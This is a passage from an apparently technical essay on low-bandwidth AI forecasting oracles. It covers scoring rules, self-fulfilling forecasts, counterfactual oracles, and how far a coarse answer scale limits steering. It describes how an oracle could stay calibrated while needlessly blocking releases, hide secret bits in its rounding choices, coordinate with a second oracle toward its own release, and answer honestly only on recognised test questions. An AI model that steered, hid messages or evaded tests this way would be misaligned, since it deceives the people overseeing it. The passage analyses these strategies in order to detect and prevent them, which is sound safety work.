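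The tie is a coincidence of this example. If the upper fixed point were 95% and the scale included it, announcing it would score 0.0475, so the oracle would choose that forecast and make a run likely. Among several fixed points, the Brier score favours the one furthest from 50%, regardless of the effect on depositors.

### How far the answer can stray

An oracle can have a reason to misreport even when there is only one fixed point. In Chan's model of self-fulfilling forecasts, the event's probability is a weighted average of the forecast and the probability without the forecast. Suppose the probability without the forecast is 30%, and the forecast has a quarter of the weight. If the oracle announces 30%, the forecast is correct and the expected Brier score is 0.21. If it announces 20%, the probability falls to 27.5% and the expected score improves to 0.205. Chan proves that every strictly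 proper scoring rule rewards some misreporting in his model, unless the probability without the forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%.

The size of the error depends on how strongly readers react. Setting the derivative of the expected Brier score to zero gives, for any best answer between 0% and 100%,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where the slope f′(p) is how fast the event's probability changes as the forecast changes. If forecasts are self-fulfilling, the slope is positive and the oracle's answers are too extreme. If they are self-defeating, the slope is negative and the answers are too close to 50%.

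Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound on the error for any strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the error is at most the distance between the answer and 50%, multiplied by the steepest slope of the event's probability as a function of the forecast. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the event's probability by more than 2, the slope is at most 0.2. Any answer is then wrong by at most 10 points and lies within 12.5 points of the fixed point. An answer of 10% is wrong by at most 8 points.

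In the paper's simulations where the event's probability was a linear function of the forecast, the worst errors reached this bound for slopes up to 0.5. With a slope of 0.5 and a fixed point just below 50%, the oracle scores best by answering 0%, although the event's true probability is then almost 25%. The worst errors shrink at steeper slopes because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely that almost any forecast is accurate.

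When readers react only weakly, a coarse scale can remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the fixed point is 10% and the event's probability rises linearly with the announced probability, with a slope of 0.05. An oracle free to give any number would announce 7.8%. On the 11-step scale the nearest answer is 10%, so the oracle gives the true probability. It would keep announcing 10% until the slope reached 0.1, where 0% scores as well as 10%.

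### Why yes-or-no questions are easier

For a yes-or-no question, designers can make the errors as small as they like by changing the scoring rule, if they know an upper limit on the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules in which the penalty for a misreport grows exponentially along the scale. At each point, the oracle then loses more from a small misreport than it could gain by changing the event's probability.

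This repair makes the penalties for misreporting very uneven. If the slope is at most 0.2 and the permitted error is one percentage point, an exponential rule penalizes a small misreport near 90% about nine million times as heavily as the same misreport near 10%. A system trained on this reward might learn very little about low risks. The designers could reverse the rule so that accuracy near 10% matters most, but forecasts near 90% would then hardly affect the reward. No other scoring rule avoids this problem, since Oesterheld and colleagues show that the unevenness must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

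The repair still leaves a choice among fixed points. In the bank-run example, a rule with its heaviest penalties near 100% would lead the oracle to forecast close to 90%, and the reversed rule would lead it to forecast close to 10%. By choosing the rule, the designers would therefore be deciding whether to favour a run. The repair also requires readers to react gradually. If a team switches from release to delay at exactly 20%, f jumps at that point and its slope has no upper limit.

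With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small. A forecast for two outcomes can only move up or down, but a forecast for three can also shift probability between two of them while the third stays the same. For any rule, Oesterheld and colleagues find a path of forecasts that would all earn the same reward if honest. They then construct a reaction to the forecasts in which moving from an honest forecast to a false one along this path makes the outcome more predictable, so the oracle earns a higher reward by being dishonest.

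The proof guarantees only a small error, about 0.013 times the slope when readers' influence is weak. With a slope of 0.2, that is less than half a percentage point, far less than the error from rounding to tenths. The simulated errors under the Brier score were much larger. In 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the oracle's best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to putting 7 percentage points too many on one outcome and 7 too few on another. The simulations used random functions rather than data on how people behave, so real readers may react more or less strongly.

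The result still favours yes-or-no questions for a low-bandwidth oracle. Splitting a three-outcome question into three yes-or-no questions helps only if the answer to each question doesn't affect the events the others are about. If one oracle answers all three and readers react to the answers together, the oracle can accept a small loss on one question for a larger gain on another.

### Questions the answer leaves alone

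The simplest precaution is to ask about events that readers can influence little or not at all. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this precise with a condition they call "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer to the list L to represent the oracle saying nothing. A question meets the condition if the answer that would earn the highest expected reward in a world where the oracle said nothing would also earn the highest expected reward when people read it.

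Suppose a model is already on the market, and the chance of a serious security breach in the next 90 days is 12% if no forecast is announced. The best answer on the 11-step scale is then 10%. If a forecast is announced, security staff read it and become more careful. If each 10 points of announced risk lowers the real risk by 1 point, 10% is still the best answer, with an expected Brier score of 0.098 compared with 0.100 for 20%. The question is top answer preserving because announcing the forecast doesn't change the best answer.

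If each 10 points of announced risk lowers the real risk by 3 points, the best answer becomes 20%. The real risk is then 6%, but the score is 0.076, which is better than the 0.082 for the more accurate answer of 10%. The oracle exaggerates the danger because frightened staff make a breach less likely and so easier to predict. This error prevents harm, but a reader who relied on the number would overspend on security, and staff who noticed the pattern would start to ignore the warnings.

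More questions meet the condition on a coarse scale than on a fine one, because a small change in the probability usually leaves the best answer on the same step. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it. The bank run is an example. Checking the condition requires estimating how readers would react to each answer, and the oracle may estimate this better than its designers can.

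### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to influence events even when the question fails this test. The oracle first commits to an answer. With a small probability, a random draw then triggers an erasure, so nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system scores the oracle once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the oracle's episode ends at once with no reward, and people read the answer afterwards.

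If E is the erasure, I_E is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, and in those cases the answer can't affect the outcome. So its best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast. The method also works with an 11-step scale.

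After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expected them to, it would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The random draw also slows testing. If designers erase one answer in 50, a test that needs 262 scored forecasts requires about 13,100 questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In an erasure, when no one read the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When people read the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6.

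The network learned only from cases in which its prediction was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It still made errors when people read its predictions, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if no one read them. After training, each company whose prediction people read made 30% more than the network had predicted. For the company that would have made 6 if no one had read its prediction, the network would have had to predict 10.5 to be right.

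Heitzig objects that a counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, although anyone who asks it a question intends to read the answer. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 40% without a forecast. The oracle announces 40%, and the announcement lowers the chance to 35.5%, so depositors who want to know what will happen have received the wrong number.

The objection is weaker for someone deciding whether to take precautions, because they need to know what would happen without them. But the forecast can also prompt precautions they hadn't planned. Suppose a release has a 30% risk if nobody reads the forecast, but engineers who saw a warning would add monitoring that halved the risk. The oracle reports 30%, and the release team delays and loses 20. Releasing with the extra monitoring would have had an expected loss of 15, plus the cost of the monitoring. The team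 could avoid this mistake by asking two questions, one about releasing with the present safeguards and one about releasing with the extra monitoring. After an erasure, the team would have to carry out the plan described in the question.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

The bank-run oracle announces 100% because it takes account of its own influence when it maximises its score. Other training methods don't reward accounting for that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss methods that repeatedly adjust the forecast to match the latest outcome, as if that outcome were fixed. In the bank-run example, if a system starts by forecasting 50%, runs occur 47.6% of the time, so it lowers its forecast and eventually settles at 10%. A system that starts at 65% settles at 90%. Each final forecast matches how often runs occur once it is announced, but the starting point determines whether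 a run is unlikely or likely.

Bengio and colleagues go further with consequence-invariant training, which is meant to make their Scientist AI disinterested. The training process may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of publishing its answers. Each training run uses a fixed set of data. People may add the observed effects of a published forecast only to the data for a later run, as ordinary facts about the world.

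The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Designers can ask it for the chance of a bank run if the newspaper prints 10%, and again if it prints 90%. It treats the printed number as something that another party has set. A separate program, called the Scaffold, then looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q)),

which means that the Predictor would still give q after allowing for the effect of publishing it. On the 11-step scale the Scaffold needs to ask only 11 questions. If several answers pass, it chooses among them by criteria that people have written down and can audit, for example the lowest predicted harm. In the bank-run example, it would print 10%. If no answer passes, it can print the one that comes closest.

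This moves the choice from a neural network to a program that people can read, which is an improvement if the Predictor's 11 answers are honest. Bengio and colleagues support that condition with an upper bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous systems among randomly initialised Predictors with a similar training loss, and the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers are small but don't measure either.

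Its argument about rarity covers harms that require many coordinated errors or a few very large ones. A self-fulfilling forecast can cause harm through a single answer with no error, such as 90% in the bank-run example. The bound gives no protection in that case, so safety depends entirely on the Scaffold's criteria. The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the training data or the prior assumptions to steer the Predictor, and it leaves open whether a Predictor could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

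Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between versions of a Predictor by their errors after deployment, because this favours versions that made self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers could break this rule by accident if they use a live test to choose between oracles and people act on the answers while the questions are still open. The release team should therefore keep all test answers sealed until the outcomes are known.

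### Reporting a range

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities, determined by a rule laid down in advance, so that neither the oracle nor its designers choose among fixed points. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result. Several sets may satisfy this condition, but Heitzig proves that one of them is contained in all the others, and the oracle reports this smallest set.

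For a yes-or-no question, he simplifies the answer to an interval. He assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the event's probability, and that readers never react to an interval more extremely than they would to some single number within it. The interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that readers would reach by repeatedly asking for a new forecast. If the chance of a bank run is 40% without a forecast, announcing 40% lowers it to 35.5%, announcing 35.5% lowers it to 30.4%, and so on down to 10%. The oracle reports "10% to 40%". If the chance without a forecast is 70%, it reports "70% to 90%".

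Neither interval contains all three fixed points. Heitzig also describes a wider version that does, which would span at least 10% to 90% in this example. It treats all the fixed points alike but gives depositors very little information.

Intervals also let the oracle transmit more information. With endpoints at multiples of 10%, there are 66 possible intervals, including those that contain a single number, so an answer can carry 6.04 bits instead of 3.46. Endpoints at multiples of 25% reduce this to 15 intervals and 3.91 bits. But Heitzig rounds endpoints outwards, so "10% to 40%" would become "0% to 50%".

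A range may leave the reader's decision open. If the release team hears "10% to 40%", its 20% threshold falls inside the range. Heitzig suggests acting on the upper end when the danger is uncertain, which here means delaying the release. The team would then delay more often than with a single number, sometimes unnecessarily.

The rule leaves the oracle no choice only if the oracle is honest about how it expects readers to react, because misstating those reactions could change which interval the rule selects. Each question has only one published answer and one outcome, so nobody finds out how readers would have reacted to the other 65 intervals. Heitzig takes the estimates of readers' reactions as given and lists how to obtain them as an open problem.

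## How much steering a coarse scale leaves

An oracle that misstates its readers' reactions, or anything else, still has to choose an answer from its list, so a short list limits what it can bring about. This limit is very strict for some outcomes, but it does not protect the release team's own decision.

### A bound from counting answers

Suppose the team worries about some unlikely result of a consultation, such as the oracle's escape. Let e be the probability of that result if somebody secretly drew one of the k permitted answers at random and announced it as the oracle's. This is the average of the result's probabilities under each of the k answers.

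Now let the oracle choose freely. Whatever it chooses, the random draw would have produced the same answer with probability 1/k, and readers would have reacted in the same way because they couldn't tell the difference. The outcome must therefore happen at least 1/k times as often with the random draw as with the oracle, so

probability of the outcome with the oracle ≤ k × e.

This holds however much the oracle knows, because the argument applies separately to each situation in which it might answer. On the 11-step scale, the oracle can raise an outcome's probability from an average of one in a million to at most 11 in a million, and it can reach that limit only if all the risk comes from one answer.

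| What the oracle may send | Possible answers | Highest probability if the average is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 11-step scale | 11 | 11 in a million |
| Whole percentage points | 101 | 101 in a million |
| A message of 100 characters | about 10¹⁴³ | No limit |
| A page of 2,000 characters | about 10²⁸⁶³ | No limit |

A random page of text has a tiny average probability of causing an escape, because almost every such page is gibberish that nobody would act on. But an oracle that can find a persuasive page needs only one, so the bound multiplies that average by the number of possible pages. Any short scale has far fewer possible outputs than free text, so switching to one provides nearly all of the protection. Going from 101 steps to 11 only divides the bound by about nine, so designers who need whole percentage points for accuracy lose little protection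 by keeping them.

The count of possible answers has to include when the oracle replies. With an 11-step scale and 24 possible reply hours, an oracle has 264 possible answers.

The bound is useful when designers can't be sure they have removed every answer that might lead to escape. They no longer have to predict what a very capable system would do with the list, only what people would do if the number were drawn at random. They still have to estimate e by judgement, because no practical experiment could measure a probability of one in a million.

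### Outcomes the bound does not cover

The release team delays at nine of the 11 steps, from 20% to 100%. A random answer would therefore cause a delay 82% of the time, and multiplying that by 11 gives a bound far above 100%, which rules nothing out. The same is true of release, which follows the other two answers. Whenever a single answer is enough to guarantee an outcome, the outcome's probability under a random answer, e, is at least 1/k, where k is the number of possible answers, so the bound is at least 100%. The team consults the oracle so that its answer can decide between release and delay, which means the bound can't limit how far the oracle steers that decision.

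Suppose the oracle knows how each release would go and lies every time, answering 0% before bad releases and 20% before good ones. A team that trusts it will lose

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28

on average, compared with 10 if it had no oracle. The team would soon discover this, because one bad outcome refutes an answer of 0%. It might not discover an oracle that answers honestly for years and lies about a single release. A good record can't rule that out. The team has to rely on the oracle's reward being episodic, and on the oracle actually pursuing that reward.

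### A calibrated oracle that blocks half of all releases

An oracle that means to steer many decisions has to keep its readers' trust. Suppose it knows how each release would go, wants as many delays as possible, and must stay calibrated. It can answer 20% before every bad release and before four ninths of the good ones, and 0% before the rest. Over 1,000 releases, this gives:

| Oracle's answer | Would go badly | Would go well | Total | Share that would go badly |
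|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

The oracle is perfectly calibrated. An honest oracle with the same knowledge would have delayed 100 releases, but this one delays 500. The team loses 20 on each delay and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is 10, the same as with no oracle. An honest oracle would have reduced that loss to 2. To the team, the oracle looks reliable and somewhat cautious, because none of the releases it approved went badly.

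A calibrated oracle can give an answer of 20% or more for at most 50% of releases. At least a fifth of the releases that get such an answer must be bad, and only 10% of all releases are bad, so the share that get one can't exceed 0.1/0.2. Calibrated answers also can't raise the team's expected loss above 10, compared with 28 for the oracle that lied every time.

The oracle needs less knowledge than this example assumes. If it can only distinguish a 2% risk from a 42% risk, it can group all the 42% cases with some of the 2% cases and answer 20% for the whole group, which makes up 44.4% of releases. The team's expected loss is again 10, because the team gains nothing by delaying at a risk of exactly 20%.

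Steering towards release is even easier, because the team already releases at its prior of 10%. The oracle can withhold its information by answering 10% every time, which is perfectly calibrated.

The oracle in the first example can also choose which 400 good releases to delay. It could pick every good release from one research group, if there were no more than 400. Checking calibration separately for each group would expose this, because that group's "20%" releases would contain too few bad ones. To pass that check, the oracle would have to spread its needless warnings across groups in proportion to the justified ones.

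All these checks need outcomes for delayed releases, so they work only if the team sometimes releases at random or asks similar questions whose outcomes don't depend on its decision.

### Calibration and persuasion

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates the strategy with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses the investigation will use, and must report the result honestly. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

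The prosecutor's limit is 0.3/0.5, just as the oracle's is 0.1/0.2. In both cases, the decision-maker's belief is exactly at the threshold when she does what the other party wants, and she is certain of the facts when she doesn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features hold generally. If the evidence against a defendant were stronger than the judge needed, the prosecutor could get more convictions by incriminating a few more innocent people.

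The prosecutor must commit to an investigation before he knows the result, while an oracle can decide what to say each time. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) shows that a calibration test can replace that commitment. In its model, a forecaster knows the true probabilities, and her readers trust her as long as she passes the test. If the pattern of events is stable over time and the penalty for failing is large enough, her best long-run result is exactly what she could achieve by designing the evidence as the prosecutor does.

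The proof rests on a description of every set of forecasts that can pass the test. The forecaster may merge cases with different true probabilities and announce their average, but she can't separate cases she is unable to tell apart. In one example, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a rising market is either 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, while precise ones improve its reputation. The platform's best strategy is to announce 15% or 85%. It keeps these forecasts calibrated by giving the wrong one on one day in nine. If the platform cared more about its reputation, it would be more precise, but it could not announce 0% or 100% for long without failing the test.

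The perfectly informed honest oracle and the one that blocks half of all releases both have a calibration error of zero. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) studies how an informed party can choose among forecasts like these to serve its own interests.

Steering of this kind doesn't require an unusually sophisticated system. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns such forecasts from past data without knowing the true probabilities. The forecasts are correct on average across all the cases where a reader takes the same action, so no reader could do better by consistently replacing one action with another. Within that constraint, the algorithm selects the forecasts that best serve whoever issues them. The paper's examples are benign, such as an electricity company whose forecasts encourage people to save power when the grid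 is under stress. But the people who train an oracle could use the same method to steer its readers for their own purposes.

Jain and Perchet show that readers can be easier to exploit when they learn what each answer means from past outcomes, so a team may not be safer if it ignores the stated probabilities and keeps its own table of how often harm has followed each answer. In their example, the forecaster uses two labels honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps them. Her average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.55 because readers keep trusting the old meanings until their averages reflect the swap.

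The release team's table would have the same weakness. If 500 answers of 0% had all preceded good releases, and the oracle then gave 0% only before bad ones, the table would not show a 20% risk until 125 releases had gone badly. A table of only the 50 most recent 0% answers would show it after ten bad releases.

### Why fewer steps do not stop it

The calibrated steerer uses only two of the 11 steps, so cutting the scale to two well-chosen answers would not hinder it. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, find that a sender trying to persuade a reader gains nothing from having more messages than there are possible states of the world or actions open to the reader, whichever is fewer. If two answers lead to the same action, the sender can merge them without changing what the reader does. Two answers are therefore enough to steer a team that can only release or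 delay. They are also enough for any yes-or-no event if the oracle knows the outcome, however many actions its readers have.

Permitting fewer answers does restrict steering on questions with many possible outcomes. Suppose a model has one of eight equally likely faults, and engineers replace a component only when they are practically certain it is the faulty one. An oracle steering toward as many replacements as possible can cause one in an eighth of cases with two permitted answers, in half of cases with five, and in every case with eight. A short list of answers would also restrict an honest oracle, which couldn't identify all eight faults either.

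Aybas and Turkel also prove a general limit on how much one more message can help the sender. If the sender's worst payoff is set at zero, going from k messages to k + 1 raises its best payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). The two messages that contribute least to the best strategy with k + 1 messages together provide at most 2/(k + 1) of its payoff. Merging them therefore leaves the sender with k messages and at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of that payoff. In the example with eight faults, going from seven answers to eight reaches the limit exactly, raising the replacement rate by one third, from 75% to 100%.

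If an oracle can choose from 11 answers, adding a twelfth answer could increase its gain from steering by at most 20%. The limit is looser for very short lists, where adding a third answer to the first two could triple the gain. On the release team's question, adding more than two answers doesn't increase the gain.

The position of the steps can matter. If the scale were 0%, 50% and 100%, the lowest answer that caused a delay would be 50%. A strictly calibrated steerer could then delay only 20% of releases, and the team's expected loss would be 4 instead of 10.

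Examiners have to allow for honest rounding, which weakens this protection. On the three-step scale, "50%" covers estimates from 25% to 75%, so a steerer could let the true average fall to 25% and delay 40% of releases. On the 11-step scale, "20%" covers estimates down to 15%, so a steerer could delay two thirds of releases, for an expected loss of 13.3, which is worse than having no oracle. The team can prevent this if it notices that harm follows "20%" only 15% of the time and treats that answer as 15%. However, the three-step scale also rounds honest estimates between 20% and 25% down to 0%, which leads the team to make some releases it should have delayed.

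### Comparing the oracle with independent forecasters

The steerer's weakness is its poor resolution. An honest oracle that knew every outcome would have a resolution of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0. The steerer leaves most of what it knows out of its forecasts, so its resolution is 0.01 and its Brier score is 0.08. An independent forecaster who can only separate questions with a 2% probability from those with a 42% probability does better, with a resolution of 0.0256 and a Brier score of 0.064. The team would need to test both on the same 410 or so questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that the steerer was less accurate.

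A more targeted comparison, like the test that Feinberg and Stewart proposed, needs fewer questions. The team sorts the oracle's 20% answers into groups according to the independent forecaster's probabilities. If the steerer chose its needless warnings at random, harm would follow in 62% of the cases where the forecaster said 42%, and in 4.4% of those where the forecaster said 2%. Over 100 questions, the team could expect about eight bad outcomes among the 14 cases in the first group and one or two among the 36 in the second. A gap that large shows that the oracle's answers left out information the forecaster had.

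Poor resolution doesn't reveal a motive, since an ignorant oracle would also miss that information. The team doesn't need to know the motive to stop relying on the oracle, or to correct for its answers by using both forecasts:

| Forecasts the team uses | Releases delayed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| Steerer only | 50% | 10 |
| Independent forecaster only | 20% | 5.6 |
| Both, if the steerer doesn't know the forecaster's answers | 13.6% | 4.3 |
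| Both, if the steerer knows them | 28% | 5.6 |
| Honest oracle with the steerer's knowledge | 10% | 2 |

In the fourth row, the team delays only when the oracle gives 20% and the forecaster gives 42%. Even a steered oracle is useful, because its answers of 0% are always right. In the fifth row, the oracle adapts to the forecaster's answers. When the forecaster gives 42%, the oracle doesn't reveal which releases are safe, and when the forecaster gives 2%, the oracle raises its stated risk to 20% for one release in ten. Its answers then pass a calibration check within each group, but the team still does no worse than it would with the forecaster alone. The team should therefore hide the forecaster's answers from the oracle.

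This comparison protects the team only from steering that makes the oracle less accurate than the best independent forecaster. If the oracle knows far more than that forecaster, it could match the forecaster's accuracy and use the rest of its knowledge to steer. A second copy of the same oracle would be a poor check, because two copies with the same aim could give the same misleading answers without communicating. A system from another developer, or a group of superforecasters, is less likely to share that aim.

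Jain and Perchet leave open which statistical tests would make honest forecasting the best strategy. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for an oracle whose only goal is a good score, as long as its answers don't affect the events or whether the answers can be scored. The steering oracle in these examples has a different goal, so the score helps the team detect the steering but doesn't remove the oracle's reason to steer.

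### Many answers and several oracles

The counting bound weakens quickly when an outcome can depend on several answers together. A series of n answers on the 11-step scale has 11ⁿ possible versions. If a random series would cause some outcome with a probability of one in a million, five freely chosen answers could raise that to at most 16%. With six answers, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability. A hundred answers can carry up to 346 bits, about as much as 73 characters of text.

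The limit grows much more slowly if the answers can't build on one another. Suppose that at every question, whatever the oracle has said before, a random answer would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing the outcome. Over 100 questions, the oracle could then raise the total probability to at most 1,100 in a million, or 0.11%. It is difficult to ensure that earlier answers don't make later ones more dangerous.

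Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with a question that has 1,024 possible answers. The designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half may be safe by itself, but together they make a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe. If the designers can't check the first half until they have the second, both oracles could contribute to a dangerous message and be rewarded when it leads to their release. The designers can prevent this by verifying the first answer, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before they consult the second.

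That remedy works less well for probabilities than for answers that are simply right or wrong. The team can still settle each reward before asking the next question, but a single outcome can't show whether an answer of 10% was correct. An oracle whose own estimate of the risk is 0% can report 20%, which adds only 0.04 to its Brier score if the release is safe, and nobody can identify that answer as false.

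An oracle could also use this freedom to hide messages. Suppose its estimates fall evenly between 0% and 100%, and it always answers with one of the two nearest steps, choosing between them according to a secret code. Each answer then carries one hidden bit, so a hundred answers could hide 21 characters. The code worsens the oracle's Brier score by only 0.0025 on average. If the differences between its scores and those of an equally good honest forecaster had a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting the code from the scores would take about 12,600 questions. People would be unlikely to notice such a message, but another AI system might be able to decode it, so the team should keep old answers away from other systems.

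In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2019) calculate how far a sender can make up for having few messages by linking many decisions. A firm presents projects to investors, who approve a project only if they think it at least 87.5% likely to be good. Half of the projects are good. With no limit on messages, the firm can get 57.1% of them approved. If it can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects and ignores half of the projects, it gets 28.6% approved. Using each message for a pair of projects raises this to 33.3%. By linking a very large number of projects, the firm can approach 51.9%, so it loses much less than half of its influence when the number of messages is halved.

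In general, Le Treust and Tomala show that only one limit matters in a large set of similar decisions, which is the number of bits the messages can supply about each decision. The steerer that blocks half of all releases supplies

0.469 − 0.5 × 0.722 = 0.108

bits about each outcome, where 0.469 is the uncertainty of a 10% risk and 0.722 that of a 20% risk. One answer from the 11-step scale could carry enough for 32 releases, and a single yes-or-no answer enough for nine. An honest oracle that knew every outcome would have to supply 0.469 bits per release, and the honest 2%/42% oracle supplies 0.16. Limiting the bits would therefore hinder either honest oracle before it hindered the steerer.

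These figures are theoretical limits for very many linked decisions, and they assume that readers know the code linking them. A team that reads each number as the risk of one release doesn't know such a code. But the calculation rules out limiting bandwidth as a defence against this kind of steering, because any limit that left an honest oracle useful would also leave enough room to steer.

### Testing without reading the answers

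Testing an oracle takes many questions, and each answer adds to how much it can communicate. In the earlier example, detecting a difference of 0.01 between two Brier scores took about 785 questions. On the 11-step scale, 785 answers can carry about 2,700 bits, or roughly 570 characters of text. If people read the answers during the test, the oracle can send them a far longer message than the designers meant to allow.

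The team can avoid most of this by testing the oracle on past questions and keeping its answers sealed. A simple program outside the oracle compares the answers with the known outcomes, prints the average score and deletes the rest. A Brier score to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so the whole test releases at most 10 bits. If the program prints only "pass" or "fail", it releases at most one bit, and the oracle can make an outcome at most twice as likely as it would be if the result were picked by a coin flip. The program can also compare the oracle's answers with those of independent forecasters and print only the result.

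Nobody acts on answers to past questions, so the oracle can't influence the events or gain by steering a decision. But the outcomes can leak to the oracle, and a good score on past questions doesn't show how it will behave when its answers matter, because an oracle that recognises old questions could answer them honestly and steer only on live ones.

To make that harder, the team can mix in live questions and choose at random which answers anyone will read, as in the counterfactual design. The oracle then can't predict which answers could affect a decision. If half of the live answers go unread, the team has to ask about 1,570 live questions to get 785 unread answers to score, and it has to make half of its decisions without the oracle. The 785 answers that people read can again carry up to 2,700 bits.
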